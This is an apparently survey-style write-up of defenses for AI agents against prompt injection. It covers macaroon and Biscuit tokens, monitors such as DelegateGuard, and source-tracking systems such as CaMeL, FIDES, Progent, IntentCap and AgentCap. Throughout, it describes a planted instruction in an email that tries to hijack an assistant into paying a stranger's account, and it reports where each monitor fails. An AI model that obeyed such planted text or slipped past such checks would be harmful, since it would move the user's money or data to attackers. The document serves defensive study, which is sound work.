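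Endo's daemon is a background process that runs guest programs in isolated workers. Guests must request any access they need, and the daemon's page says the user answers these requests through a private channel that guests can't use. In *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, the developer kriskowal proposes running an AI agent as one of these guests. The agent would have to request even the network address and credential it needs to reach its language model. When the model wrote code, the user would see a request from the agent to run it.

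This is a plan for a first version, so it provides no evidence yet on how well users would judge such requests. Endo can enforce its rules only on programs that run inside it or use its protocol for remote objects. The firm's payment service does neither, so the firm needs a permission that it can send over the ordinary web.

### Macaroons and the invoice payment

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a design for such a permission. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. Its security depends on HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Someone without the key can't compute the code for a new message or recover the key from a code.

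To create a macaroon, a service chooses a secret root key K and an identifier that will later remind it which key it used. The first signature is

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Each added caveat produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats in order, and only the latest signature. The payment service and the firm might build one for Marlow Print like this.

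| Who adds it | What they add | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Identifier: `firm-0317` | s₀ = HMAC(K, `firm-0317`) |
| Payment service | `operation = pay` | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, `operation = pay`) |
| Firm's host program | `amount <= 2400` | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, `amount <= 2400`) |
| Firm's host program | `account = 4471` | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, `account = 4471`) |
| Firm's host program | `time < 17:00 today` | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, `time < 17:00 today`) |

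The host gives the assistant the version that ends in s₄. When the assistant requests a payment, the payment service finds K from the identifier, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₄. It then checks the request against every caveat. A payment to the stranger's account, say 9902, fails the caveat in the fourth row.

Suppose the stranger's instructions control everything the assistant does, and the assistant deletes the account caveat. The service will now expect the signature HMAC(s₂, `time < 17:00 today`). The assistant would need s₂ to compute that, but it has only s₄ and can't compute s₂ from it. Raising the limit to $24,000 fails for the same reason. The assistant can add `account = 9902` with a valid new signature, but the service requires every caveat to hold, and no single payment can go to both accounts, so the addition only makes the token useless.

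This protection applies only to whoever receives the narrowed version. The host still has the version that ends in s₁, which can pay anyone any amount. If the host gave that version to the assistant and relied on it to add the caveats, a hijacked assistant could skip them, so the narrowing has to happen before the model is involved. The caveats in the table also don't stop the assistant from paying the same $2,400 twice before five o'clock. To prevent that, the payment service would have to keep a record of which macaroons it had already honored.

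The host in this example also needs to know Marlow Print's account number. If it doesn't, it can use a third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service and which Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. Here the other service would be the firm's accounts system:

1. The host generates a fresh key and encrypts it twice. One copy, together with the condition `supplier = Marlow Print`, is readable only by the accounts system. The host encrypts the other copy with the macaroon's current signature, which the payment service can recompute. Both go into the caveat.
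2. The assistant sends the first copy to the accounts system, which decrypts it and looks up the supplier.
3. The accounts system returns a second macaroon, called a discharge, whose chain of signatures starts from the fresh key. It adds its own caveat, `account = 4471`.
4. The assistant cryptographically ties the discharge to the original macaroon, so that a dishonest service which received it couldn't reuse it elsewhere, and sends both with the payment request.
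5. The payment service recovers the fresh key from the second copy, verifies the discharge and enforces the caveats in both macaroons.

The assistant carries all the messages but cannot choose the account. The payment service also needs no relationship with the firm's accounts system. The remaining task is to make sure the supplier's name came from the manager's request.

The main drawback of macaroons is that only the service that issued one can verify it. Verification requires the root key, and anyone who has that key can create new macaroons with any caveats they like. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons' only advantages over older systems based on public-key certificates are efficiency and ease of adoption. However, adoption has not been especially easy. In *Macaroons*, Madden (2024) lists reasons not to use them, including that they have no standard and that few people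 like a widely used macaroon library. Madden's slides also show a way to combine macaroons with OAuth by using OAuth fields such as audience and expiry as caveats.

### Biscuit

Biscuit keeps the ability to add restrictions offline but replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the token's first block with a private root key. According to Biscuit's library documentation, each block's signature covers the block's content and a public key for the next block. The token carries the matching private key, so a holder can sign one more block of restrictions, attach a new key pair for the next holder, and discard the old private key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain.

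In the invoice example, the firm's own gateway could therefore check the token before the request left the firm's network, and the payment company's fraud department could check it again, but neither could create tokens. Biscuit's specification also lets a holder seal a token so that nobody can add anything to it.

The restrictions themselves are different too. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), by the hosting company behind the format, complains that a macaroon caveat is basically a string of bytes, so each developer has to invent a way to write conditions and test them. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a small logic language. The amount and account limits could read:

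`check if account("4471"), amount($a), $a <= 2400`

The same language can express roles, hierarchies and chains of delegation. That makes Biscuit a better fit for a company that wants several services to interpret a restriction the same way. But more expressive rules are easier to get wrong, and a service will enforce a rule even if it is badly written.

Neither format makes revocation easy. Biscuit gives each token a unique revocation identifier, but someone else has to maintain and distribute the list of revoked tokens, according to a copy of its introductory documentation on RustRepo. Birgisson and colleagues suggest several ways to handle revocation with macaroons, including tokens that last only seconds and third-party caveats that require fresh proof from a revocation service. A short lifetime is probably enough for a single payment, but an agent that works for a week needs a better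 solution.

Biscuit is still under development. The Eclipse Foundation, which now hosts the project, lists two releases in 2025 and a progress review in July 2026.

### DelegateGuard

An agent often splits its task among other agents and may have to protect data as well as money. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies capabilities to this case. It keeps all permissions in a table inside a monitor, a program outside the language model that must approve every tool call, message, memory write and delegation.

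Each permission, or grant, is a tuple:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

In the paper's running example, a user asks an orchestrator agent to summarize a confidential contract. The orchestrator asks a second agent to format the summary.

| Part of the grant | Meaning | Orchestrator's grant | Formatter's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | Who holds it | Orchestrator | Formatter |
| p | Purpose | `contract.summarize` | `contract.summarize/format` |
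| L | Labels of data it may carry | `contract.confidential` | `contract.confidential` |
| O | Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| S | Sinks, the places it may send data | The user, internal systems | The user |
| d | How many more times it can be passed on | At least once | Fewer times than the orchestrator's |
| r | Whether it has been revoked | No | No |

When an agent proposes an action, the proposal states who is acting (hₐ), for what purpose (pₐ), with which operation (oₐ), on data with which labels (Lₐ), and to which sink (sₐ). The monitor allows it only if all of these conditions hold:

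- hₐ = h
- pₐ is p or a sub-purpose of p
- oₐ ∈ O
- Lₐ ⊆ L
- sₐ ∈ S
- neither this grant nor any grant above it in the chain has been revoked

An agent creates a grant for another agent under a similar rule. The new grant, or child, must have the same purpose as its parent grant or a sub-purpose of it. The child's labels, operations and sinks must be subsets of the parent's, and its d must be smaller. The parent must also be active and have a d above zero. Every chain of grants is therefore finite, and no agent in it can have more authority than the first grant gives. A trusted program called the adapter creates that first grant, and in the prototype it uses templates to do so.

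Suppose the contract contains a planted instruction to send its restrictive covenants to an outside web address. If the formatter follows the instruction, the monitor blocks the transfer because the address isn't among the formatter's sinks. The orchestrator can't grant the formatter that sink because it doesn't have it either.

Revoking a grant also revokes everything below it. Many agent frameworks queue jobs, so a formatter may start work after the user has canceled the summary. The formatter's own grant may still look valid, but the monitor checks the whole chain and finds the canceled grant. DelegateGuard can do this more easily than macaroons or Biscuit because one program keeps the table and checks every use. However, revocation can't stop an action that bypasses that program.

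Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the system with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in conversations lasting several turns. They used five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling, summarizing contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. They ran each workflow with three arrangements of agents and three places to hide the attacker's instructions, for a total of 45 attacked runs, and paired each attacked run with a harmless one. After a refusal, the agent could revise its plan and try once more. In one email attack, the agent repeated the forbidden request and the monitor refused it again.

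Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. The agents completed all 45 harmless tasks with the monitor on.

All nine leaks came from code review, which had nine attacked runs, so every attack on it succeeded. The agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read, so a comment containing the secret passed every check. The monitor does not inspect content, and the researchers prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks. In the other four workflows, the monitor stopped every leak in 36 attacked runs. The overall leak rate of 20% therefore averages a 100% rate in code review and a 0% rate elsewhere, and it would change with the share of workflows that publish something.

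The test is weaker evidence of how often agents would misbehave in real use. The baseline without the monitor recorded 38 leaks, but it counts any action the attacker wanted as carried out once the model proposes it, and a model this small is easy to mislead. The monitor's decisions don't depend on the model, so its refusals should carry over to better models. In a smaller check with four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, 11% to 20% of runs leaked, again only through code review.

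The perfect score on harmless tasks is harder to generalize. Each workflow had one legitimate destination, which the researchers knew in advance and wrote into the grant. They also didn't test long projects, where an agent may discover halfway through that it needs something nobody listed.

### A broker for each handover

*Delegation Without Trust*, which found that no existing standard met all eight of its requirements, also describes a broker that tries to meet them together. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote it in about 160 lines of Python. Its tokens resemble macaroons, but an agent can't narrow one by itself. It has to ask the broker, which then follows the pattern of OAuth token exchange:

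1. The broker verifies the identity of the agent that wants to delegate and checks that the token belongs to it.
2. It issues a new token with narrower permissions and a short lifetime, which works only for the agent receiving it.
3. It checks every tool call against the token and records the delegation chain in a log that reveals tampering.
4. If someone revokes a token, it also rejects the tokens derived from it.

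Unlike macaroons, this design doesn't allow offline delegation. If the broker is down, nobody can delegate or call a tool, and an attacker who steals its secret can forge any token. In return, the firm gets a complete record and control over who uses each token. That seems like a good trade for a firm with one payment service and a few agents.

Dantuluri and Sundi attacked the broker in eleven ways, including removing restrictions and reusing a stolen token, and every attack failed. The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token did work when the thief could also present the victim's identity, as they expected.

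They then measured what a hijacked sub-agent could do in 2,000 randomly generated delegation scenarios. The artificial environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The sub-agent could perform all of them with an ordinary bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

These numbers follow largely from the design. A sub-agent could reach whatever its token covered, which was everything for the bearer token and one or two actions for the broker's tokens. If the tasks had needed 50 actions each, the broker's average would have been 50. *Delegation Without Trust* puts more weight on a more useful result, that a sub-agent's reach under the broker stays the same however large the environment gets. A company could connect a thousand new tools without giving an existing sub-agent any new power.

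The experiment didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show whether an agent can finish real work with so few permissions. It also measures safety by the size of a grant. A grant to "make a payment" counts as one action even if it covers the whole payment service and not just Marlow Print's account.

### Old objections to capabilities

Capabilities and access lists differ in how programs make requests. An old objection is that they are equivalent because both store the same table of permissions, but Miller and colleagues point out that the table shows permissions at a single moment and omits the rules for changing them. In practice, those rules differ in two ways that matter for agents.

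An access list must name everyone on it, and somebody has to keep the names current. Administrators therefore tend to list user accounts, and every program a user runs gets the same permissions. A capability system can give each running copy of a program its own permissions. Also, a person who can change one entry on an access list can usually change the others, whereas the holder of a capability can pass it on without gaining any power over who else has access. An assistant could therefore bring in a helper without administrator rights.

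Miller and colleagues present both as facts about the access-list systems they knew. Zero-trust systems can now give each agent its own identity, and a supplier-list rule would also stop the stranger. But the firm has to write that rule in advance, whereas a capability for one account automatically excludes all others.

Miller and colleagues answer the other classic objection, that nobody can take a capability back, by granting access through a go-between that can be switched off. David Redell described this solution in 1974. It also works for permissions that someone has passed on. If Alice lends Bob access to Carol through a go-between and Bob passes it to Ted, Alice can cut off both by switching off the go-between.

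Not everyone found these replies convincing. Miller told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread* (2003) that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. Twelve years later, Jerry Leichter praised much of it but complained that Miller and colleagues "cheat" a bit by answering each objection with an extension to the capability model. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that the supposed proofs that capabilities can't support revocation are mistaken because they considered only who holds which permission, and ignored what programs such as go-betweens can do with those permissions.

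Leichter's complaint is partly valid for agents, because most agents will use tokens and the replies to the complaint work best for object references. Miller and colleagues concede that revocation and confinement (keeping authority within a chosen group of programs) are real problems when capabilities are like keys that anyone can copy and give to anyone else. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens can be copied and shared in this way.

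The confinement problem goes back to an argument Earl Boebert made in 1984. In his example, a program with low clearance writes one of its capabilities into memory that a program with high clearance can read. The second program then uses that capability to leak secrets to the lower level. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems store capabilities separately from data, so a program that can read the memory can't extract a working capability from it. But a language model reads and writes only text, so an access token in its context is data, and a hijacked agent can put it in an email.

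The obvious remedy is to keep tokens away from the model, or at least to bind each one to a key the model never sees. DelegateGuard and the broker keep the decisions outside the model for a similar reason. Alan Karp, who edits the draft by Bucci and colleagues, proposes going further with an "Agent Policy Enforcer," a program without AI that holds every secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. In the most extreme version, the agent could communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer, which would block dangerous requests.

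## Permissions tied to the user's request and the source of each value

An enforcer that holds every secret still has to distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and the two may differ in a single argument. For example, even a token limited to one payment authorizes a theft if the account number came from a stranger's email. Intent-sensitive designs therefore check where each value came from and whether the user's request supports it.

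### Why each argument needs its own check

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to boss@company.com. The page has to determine the body of the email, but it should never determine the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* to argue that a security check should treat each argument of a call separately.

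A monitor that makes one decision for the whole call, based on whether any argument comes from an untrusted source, provably must sometimes fail. For example, when an agent emails a summary of a web page, an honest call has web content in the body, and a hijacked call also has it in the recipient field. The monitor treats the two calls alike, so it must either block both, which stops the agent from emailing summaries, or allow both, which sends a summary to the attacker.

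PACT gives each argument in a call a role. Recipients, web addresses, shell commands and passwords determine where a call goes or what it does, so they need a trusted source. The text of a message or report can come from anywhere. When the agent combines several values, the result records all their sources and takes the lowest trust level among them. An attacker therefore can't make an account number look trustworthy by having the model copy it into a summary first.

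This approach doesn't require any part of the system to recognize an attack. An attacker can reword a planted instruction until it gets past a filter, but rewording an email doesn't change the fact that an account number in it came from a stranger. The source of a value is therefore a better basis for security than a model's judgment, provided the system records sources correctly.

In practice the record is often wrong. When Fan and colleagues had software infer the roles and sources for 20 real MCP tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the sources right. PACT uses the more cautious label when the correct one is uncertain, so many of these errors probably block legitimate calls instead of letting attacks through.

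### CaMeL

In 2023 Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, proposed splitting an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and plans the tool calls, but never reads emails or web pages. A quarantined model reads them but has no tools. Each result gets a name such as `$email-summary-1`, which the privileged model can use to have the summary displayed without seeing its text.

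This stops planted text from changing which actions the agent takes, but the text can still change their targets. Researchers at Google DeepMind found this gap, as Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says his address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted text there, that model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will use it without seeing it.

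The researchers' solution is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the March invoice, it might write:

```
message = search_mail("Marlow Print March invoice")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", message)
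make_payment(bill.amount, bill.account)
```

The privileged model writes this program before either model reads the stranger's message, so the hidden sentence can't add a second payment or forward the mailbox, though it can still change `bill.account`.

CaMeL deals with that by tracking data, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that takes the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns a decision. If the policy allows payments only to accounts from trusted sources, the interpreter will refuse this payment because `bill.account` is tagged as coming from an email. A CaMeL system can also ask the user to approve a doubtful value.

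Debenedetti and colleagues call CaMeL's tags capabilities, but the tags don't give their holder permission to do something, as macaroons and object references do. Each tag describes a value, and policies determine what can be done with it. Somebody has to write and maintain those policies, which Willison considers the design's main weakness.

CaMeL also applies its policies one call at a time while the program runs, so it may find a problem only after doing most of the work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. One of its rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data. CaMeLoT would therefore reject the program above and show the privileged model which path broke the rule. The model could then write a version that takes the account from the firm's supplier records, if the policy treats those records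 as trusted.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Microsoft called FIDES. Information-flow control is an older branch of security that tracks how data moves through a program.

FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Data derived from several sources is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every source may read it. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

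These rules greatly restrict an ordinary agent because a language model's output might depend on anything it has read. After the model reads one outside email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would stop the agent from paying anyone.

FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to a tool or to a quarantined model. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the planning model chooses one call at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It can read a variable's contents when the task requires it, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

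Before each call, a policy engine applies rules to the labels. The two basic rules are:

- An action with real consequences may go ahead only if the call is trusted.
- A call that sends data may go ahead only if everyone who would receive the data may read it.

A finer policy for messages requires the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but lets the message contain untrusted text. Fan and colleagues claim that FIDES and CaMeL can't make this distinction. This criticism is too harsh on the designs, since Willison's account of CaMeL includes a rule that checks only the recipient. But it does apply to the experiments by Costa and colleagues, who tested policies that did not check arguments.

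FIDES can also limit how much information from untrusted text reaches the planning model. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if someone has recently emailed to request a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and can return only yes or no to the planning model. An attacker can influence that answer but can't use it to pass along an instruction.

Attackers still have some influence. Planted text might cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and someone who can see the sequence of tool calls might infer something about the data behind them. Costa and colleagues also assume that the data already has correct labels or that the system can infer them from context. Microsoft made FIDES available to developers in its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

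### Progent

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild their agents, and FIDES requires them to label their data. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, propose a system that needs neither. Progent sits between an agent and its tools and compares each call with a list of rules about tool names and arguments. If the manager had asked for a payment of $2,400 to account 4471, the list might include:

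`allow make_payment when account == "4471" and amount <= 2400`

Progent checks each call against the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. This check doesn't use a language model, so it would block a payment to the stranger's account, 9902, no matter what led the agent to propose it.

A language model does write the rules, which spares people from writing a policy for every task. It writes the first version from the user's request alone, before anyone has had a chance to plant text in front of it. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes, and by then it may have read an attacker's instructions. A solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, therefore compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

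A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval from a person or an automatic rule, depending on the settings. A hijacked policy model therefore can't give the agent a new tool without this approval.

However, the solver checks only whether the set of allowed calls has grown. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the agent is at first allowed to send Slack messages to anyone. After it looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to that one recipient. The same step could go wrong with the invoice if the first version of the policy allows a payment to any account because the manager didn't give a number. After reading the stranger's email, the model could propose allowing payments only to account 9902. Progent would apply this change without anyone's approval because it narrows the policy.

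Progent's guarantee still holds in that case, since the original rule already allowed payments to the stranger. The mistake was using an email to determine how to narrow the rule. To catch this mistake, a system needs to track which source supplied each part of a permission.

### IntentCap

*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, September 2026) introduces IntentCap, which treats a permission as a form with several fields, such as the tool, the destination and the approval. Each field has a single owner, and only that owner can fill it.

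In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue (a public or private note to a software project's developers) in a named GitHub repository. The agent follows a Skill, a package of instructions for a particular kind of work. Four sources contribute to the permission.

| Source | Fields it owns | What it supplies in this task |
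|---|---|---|
| User intent | Goal, selected objects, destinations, approvals | The two PDFs and the repository `org/proj` |
| Workflow instructions | Which procedures the agent may follow | Extract the tables, save them and report |
| Tool schemas | How to call each tool, and which credentials it uses | The format of a call that creates an issue |
| Runtime environment | Values the agent observes while working | The contents of the tables |

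The PDFs are part of the runtime environment, so they can supply the numbers in the spreadsheets and some of the text of the issue, but never the repository, the network destination or the approval. If a PDF contains hidden instructions to create the issue in `attacker/repo`, a list of banned web domains won't block it, since that repository and the intended one are both on GitHub. IntentCap blocks it because the repository name came from a PDF, and only the user can set that field.

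The same rule catches accidents. If the Skill runs all the text from the PDFs together, the model might mistake a table heading for the repository's name and send the issue to the wrong place, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

IntentCap handles a request in several steps:

1. A source labeler classifies each input by where it arrived. The user's messages count as user intent and tool responses as runtime environment. If a user pastes a document into a message, its origin is ambiguous, and the prototype doesn't let it fill any field that carries authority.
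2. An intent issuer reads the files, destinations and approvals that the user selected or named. These set the most that the agent may do.
3. A compiler, which is a language model, proposes a lease. This is a short-lived permission for one operation on one object, with set arguments, a budget, an expiry and a limit on delegation.
4. A deterministic checker accepts or rejects the lease before the action takes place.

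The lease for the GitHub issue names `org/proj` and points to the words in the user's request that contain it. Zheng and colleagues call this pointer a witness. The checker verifies that the request contains those words and that the lease grants nothing beyond what the user authorized. The lease allows one issue and expires after its first use. A lease for `attacker/repo` would have no witness in the request, so the checker would reject it.

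Leases can only narrow permissions. The compiler may choose one of several destinations the user approved or ask for a shorter time limit, but it can't add a destination or extend an approval. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, that agent receives a narrower lease. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker may fully control both the planning model and the compiler. This is sensible because both read text from strangers and neither makes the final decision.

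IntentCap also enforces leases in the operating system, limiting which files, programs and network connections the agent can use. Otherwise, a script that the agent runs could send data out without making a tool call.

### Testing IntentCap by replay

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on events from four existing benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant instructions in the data that an agent's tools return, MCPTox puts them in the tools themselves, and tau2-bench tests agents in conversation with users. The checker accepted none of the unsafe actions in 3,746 security-sensitive events. It also covered all 3,813 harmless actions in a test modeled on tau2-bench.

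The researchers then treated all four sources as one trusted source. Of 3,823 events that the checker should have denied, it accepted 3,593, or 94%. Merging only two sources caused fewer errors, but the checker still wrongly accepted between 1,662 and 1,928 events in each of the three combinations they tried.

These failures partly follow from the design, since a checker that relies on sources will do badly when it can't distinguish them. They are still informative because, with the sources merged, IntentCap's other checks stopped only 230 of the 3,823 events. In a smaller test with seven workflows that the researchers wrote, a rule-based policy with no field ownership accepted all seven violations.

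A replay can't show how a live attacker would respond. The events were fixed in advance, so nobody searched for inputs that the labeler would misclassify. An agent also couldn't react to a refusal by trying another route or giving up, so the results for harmless actions show only that the checker would permit each step, not that an agent would finish its task. Zheng and colleagues leave live attacks, attacks on the labeler and compiler, and the time the checks take for future work. The zero is good evidence that the checker applies its rules correctly to labeled events, but it isn't an estimate of how often attacks on a working agent would succeed.

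IntentCap works best for the March invoice if the manager names the account. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay Marlow Print $2,400 at account 4471 for that invoice. The intent issuer records 4471 as the only permitted destination. If the stranger's hidden sentence leads the compiler to propose account 9902, the checker finds no witness for that number in the request and rejects the lease. The email can still supply the invoice number for the payment reference, just as the PDFs can supply text for the issue. The manager's original request is a harder case because it named only a supplier and a month, so the account number exists only in documents.

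### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) combines a check on sources with tokens like those used in capability-based security. When an agent proposes a tool call, the AgentCap system decides whether to issue a token for it. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token before forwarding the call.

A developer writes the policy in advance. The sample policy for a bank includes a `send_money` permission, which an agent may use to pay a bill or send a payment. The agent must first have permission to check the balance, and the resulting token works for one call within 30 seconds. The policy also marks the recipient as a bound parameter, an argument whose source AgentCap must check.

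AgentCap issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The table shows how they apply to a call that would pay the stranger, assuming the manager named account 4471.

| Condition | Payment to account 9902 |
|---|---|
| AgentCap has not confined the agent to a sandbox | Met |
| The tool matches a permission in the policy's catalog | Met |
| Every bound argument has an acceptable source | Not met, because 9902 appears only in an email |
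| The policy allows the purpose that the agent states | Met, because the agent can say it is paying a bill |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | Met, unless earlier incidents have lowered it |
| The agent holds a valid token for each prerequisite | Met, if it has a token for checking the balance |
| The new token would not complete a forbidden combination | Met, unless the agent holds a conflicting permission |

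AgentCap checks the conditions in this order and stops at the third. A payment to 4471 would pass because the number appears in the manager's request.

The fourth condition gives little protection here because the stated purpose comes from the model, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not trust. The condition mainly ties the token to one approved purpose so that the agent can't use it for another.

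The firm therefore depends on the source check to protect its money. AgentCap records which sources each value came from. The user's request is trusted, and a developer can also mark application data, such as the firm's supplier records, as trusted. Free text from emails and documents is untrusted. AgentCap rejects a bound argument if it appears only in untrusted content. A value that appears in both the manager's request and the invoice passes, so an attacker can't block an honest payment by mentioning its account number in an email.

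This protection covers only the arguments that the developer remembers to bind. The sample policy binds the recipient but not the amount. If the stranger's email had left the account alone and raised the bill to $24,000, the check on sources would not have stopped the payment. The developer can close this gap by adding the amount to the list. In their own tests, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that AgentCap reduced the success of attacks in every setting, but with the older model GPT-4o some still succeeded by changing arguments that the policy didn't bind or by planting values in unlabeled fields.

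AgentCap's token also contains less than the invoice macaroon, whose caveats included the account number. It lists the agent, action, resource, purpose, session and limits on use, but not the recipient. AgentCap checks the recipient when it issues the token, then relies on its own software to send the tool the same call it checked. The design assumes that software is trusted, so this isn't a flaw under its assumptions. But a payment service that received only the token could not tell which account it was for.

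Before using an AgentCap policy, developers can test it with an analysis program that looks for combinations of permissions that could leak data and for tasks that the rules make impossible. In a customer-service policy, the program found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the rules for deletion both required a permission and prohibited agents from holding it. Mistakes like this are easy to make when a policy has several kinds of rules.

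### Trusted sources and wrong values

A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. In an example from *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026), a user asks an agent to send a summary to the user's manager, but the agent mistakenly picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on sources alone would allow the email, because the directory is trusted and nobody has planted anything in it.

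Similarly, if the firm's developer marked the supplier records as trusted, AgentCap's source check would accept any supplier's account from them. An assistant that confused Marlow Print with another supplier could then pay the wrong company. If the manager had named the account, IntentCap would block the payment, because it also compares the destination with the request.

Ameur and colleagues built IntentFlow, a system that makes both comparisons. They tested it on 50 cases in which the wrong value came from trusted material. A check on sources alone let all 50 through, while IntentFlow blocked them all and still allowed 50 harmless tasks.

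In a larger test with 200 attacks, 101 succeeded against the check on sources and 74 against a check that only compared values with the user's request. IntentFlow, which also inspects database queries, let 24 through, all of which changed the content of a message, event or file. The researchers calculate that information about sources accounted for at most 16 of the blocked attacks. This suggests that comparing values with the request matters more than checking their sources, at least when the system has a correct interpretation of the request, which the benchmark supplied in these tests. Sources could matter more when a model has to work out what the user authorized, but Ameur and colleagues did not measure this.

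Comparing a value with the user's request can still let a wrong value through. IntentFlow accepts any fragment of the user's text, so ager@company.com passes if the user wrote manager@company.com. It also accepts a file as a destination even if the user mentioned it only as a source. *CapLite* (2026) describes a stricter design for small language models, in which a recipient or account must exactly match a complete value that the user stated or confirmed. This prevents the first error. Preventing the second requires the system to identify each value's role in the request, and IntentCap has separate fields for this purpose.

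Checks on sources also fail if an attacker corrupts a source that the system is normally right to trust. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) identifies this limit in AuthGraph, a design that records which tool supplied each argument and compares it with the tool that should have. If the stranger persuaded someone at the firm to change Marlow Print's entry in the supplier records, the false account number would come from those records, as expected, and the check would pass. Comparing the number with the manager's request would catch the change only if the manager had written the account number in the request.

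## What identity checks and rate limits can show

Tracking the source of every value takes new software and careful labeling. Many services already have two simpler controls: they verify who is calling, and they limit how often. How much these controls reveal about a call depends on the question. The table lists four questions an operator might ask, using the $2,400 payment into the stranger's account, 9902, as the example.

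| Question | What can settle it | Answer for the payment to 9902 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | A verified identity | The firm's assistant, acting for the manager |
| Has someone stolen the token? | Proof that the caller holds the key tied to it | No |
| Is this call permitted? | A policy that covers the call's arguments | Yes, unless the policy restricts the account |
| Does the call serve the user? | A comparison with the user's request and the source of each value | No |

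A verified identity shows who is making a call and helps determine whether the call is permitted, because the policy engine uses the identity to look up permissions. But it can't show whether the call serves the user, since an assistant has the same identity before and after it reads a stranger's email.

A normal request rate is even weaker evidence that an agent's calls are honest. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that expiry times and rate limits restrict when and how often an agent uses a credential, but can't distinguish an honest call from an attacker's within the same limits.

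### Two audits of agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that passes text to the model and runs the tool calls the model writes. Two studies from 2026 examined whether popular frameworks check those calls before running them.

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between offering an agent a tool and authorizing a particular use of it. A developer who gives an agent a refund tool has decided that it may issue refunds, but somebody still has to decide whether it may refund a particular amount to a particular account. The audit looked for a fixed check that would run between the model's call and its execution, examine the argument values, and refuse the call if anything went wrong. None of the three frameworks had one by default.

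LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up a tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. They commonly check that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number would also pass that check. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and, if it doesn't, sends the model a "not found" message without raising a security alert. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, lets developers restrict the API key and the types of action an agent can take. Within those restrictions, its public code passes along whatever amount and customer the model chose. Stripe's own servers may check more, but the audit didn't cover them.

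*Delegation Without Trust* tested the defaults of LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP against four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen prevented none of them. MCP got partial credit for stolen tokens, because each token works at only one server, and no credit for the other three threats.

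The studies ran some of the frameworks and only read the code or specification of others.

| Framework | Mellafe Zuvic | *Delegation Without Trust* |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Read the code and ran it | Not covered |
| LangGraph | Read the code | Ran it |
| LlamaIndex | Read the code and ran it | Not covered |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Read the code | Not covered |
| CrewAI | Not covered | Read the code |
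| AutoGen | Not covered | Read the code |
| MCP authorization | Not covered | Read the specification |

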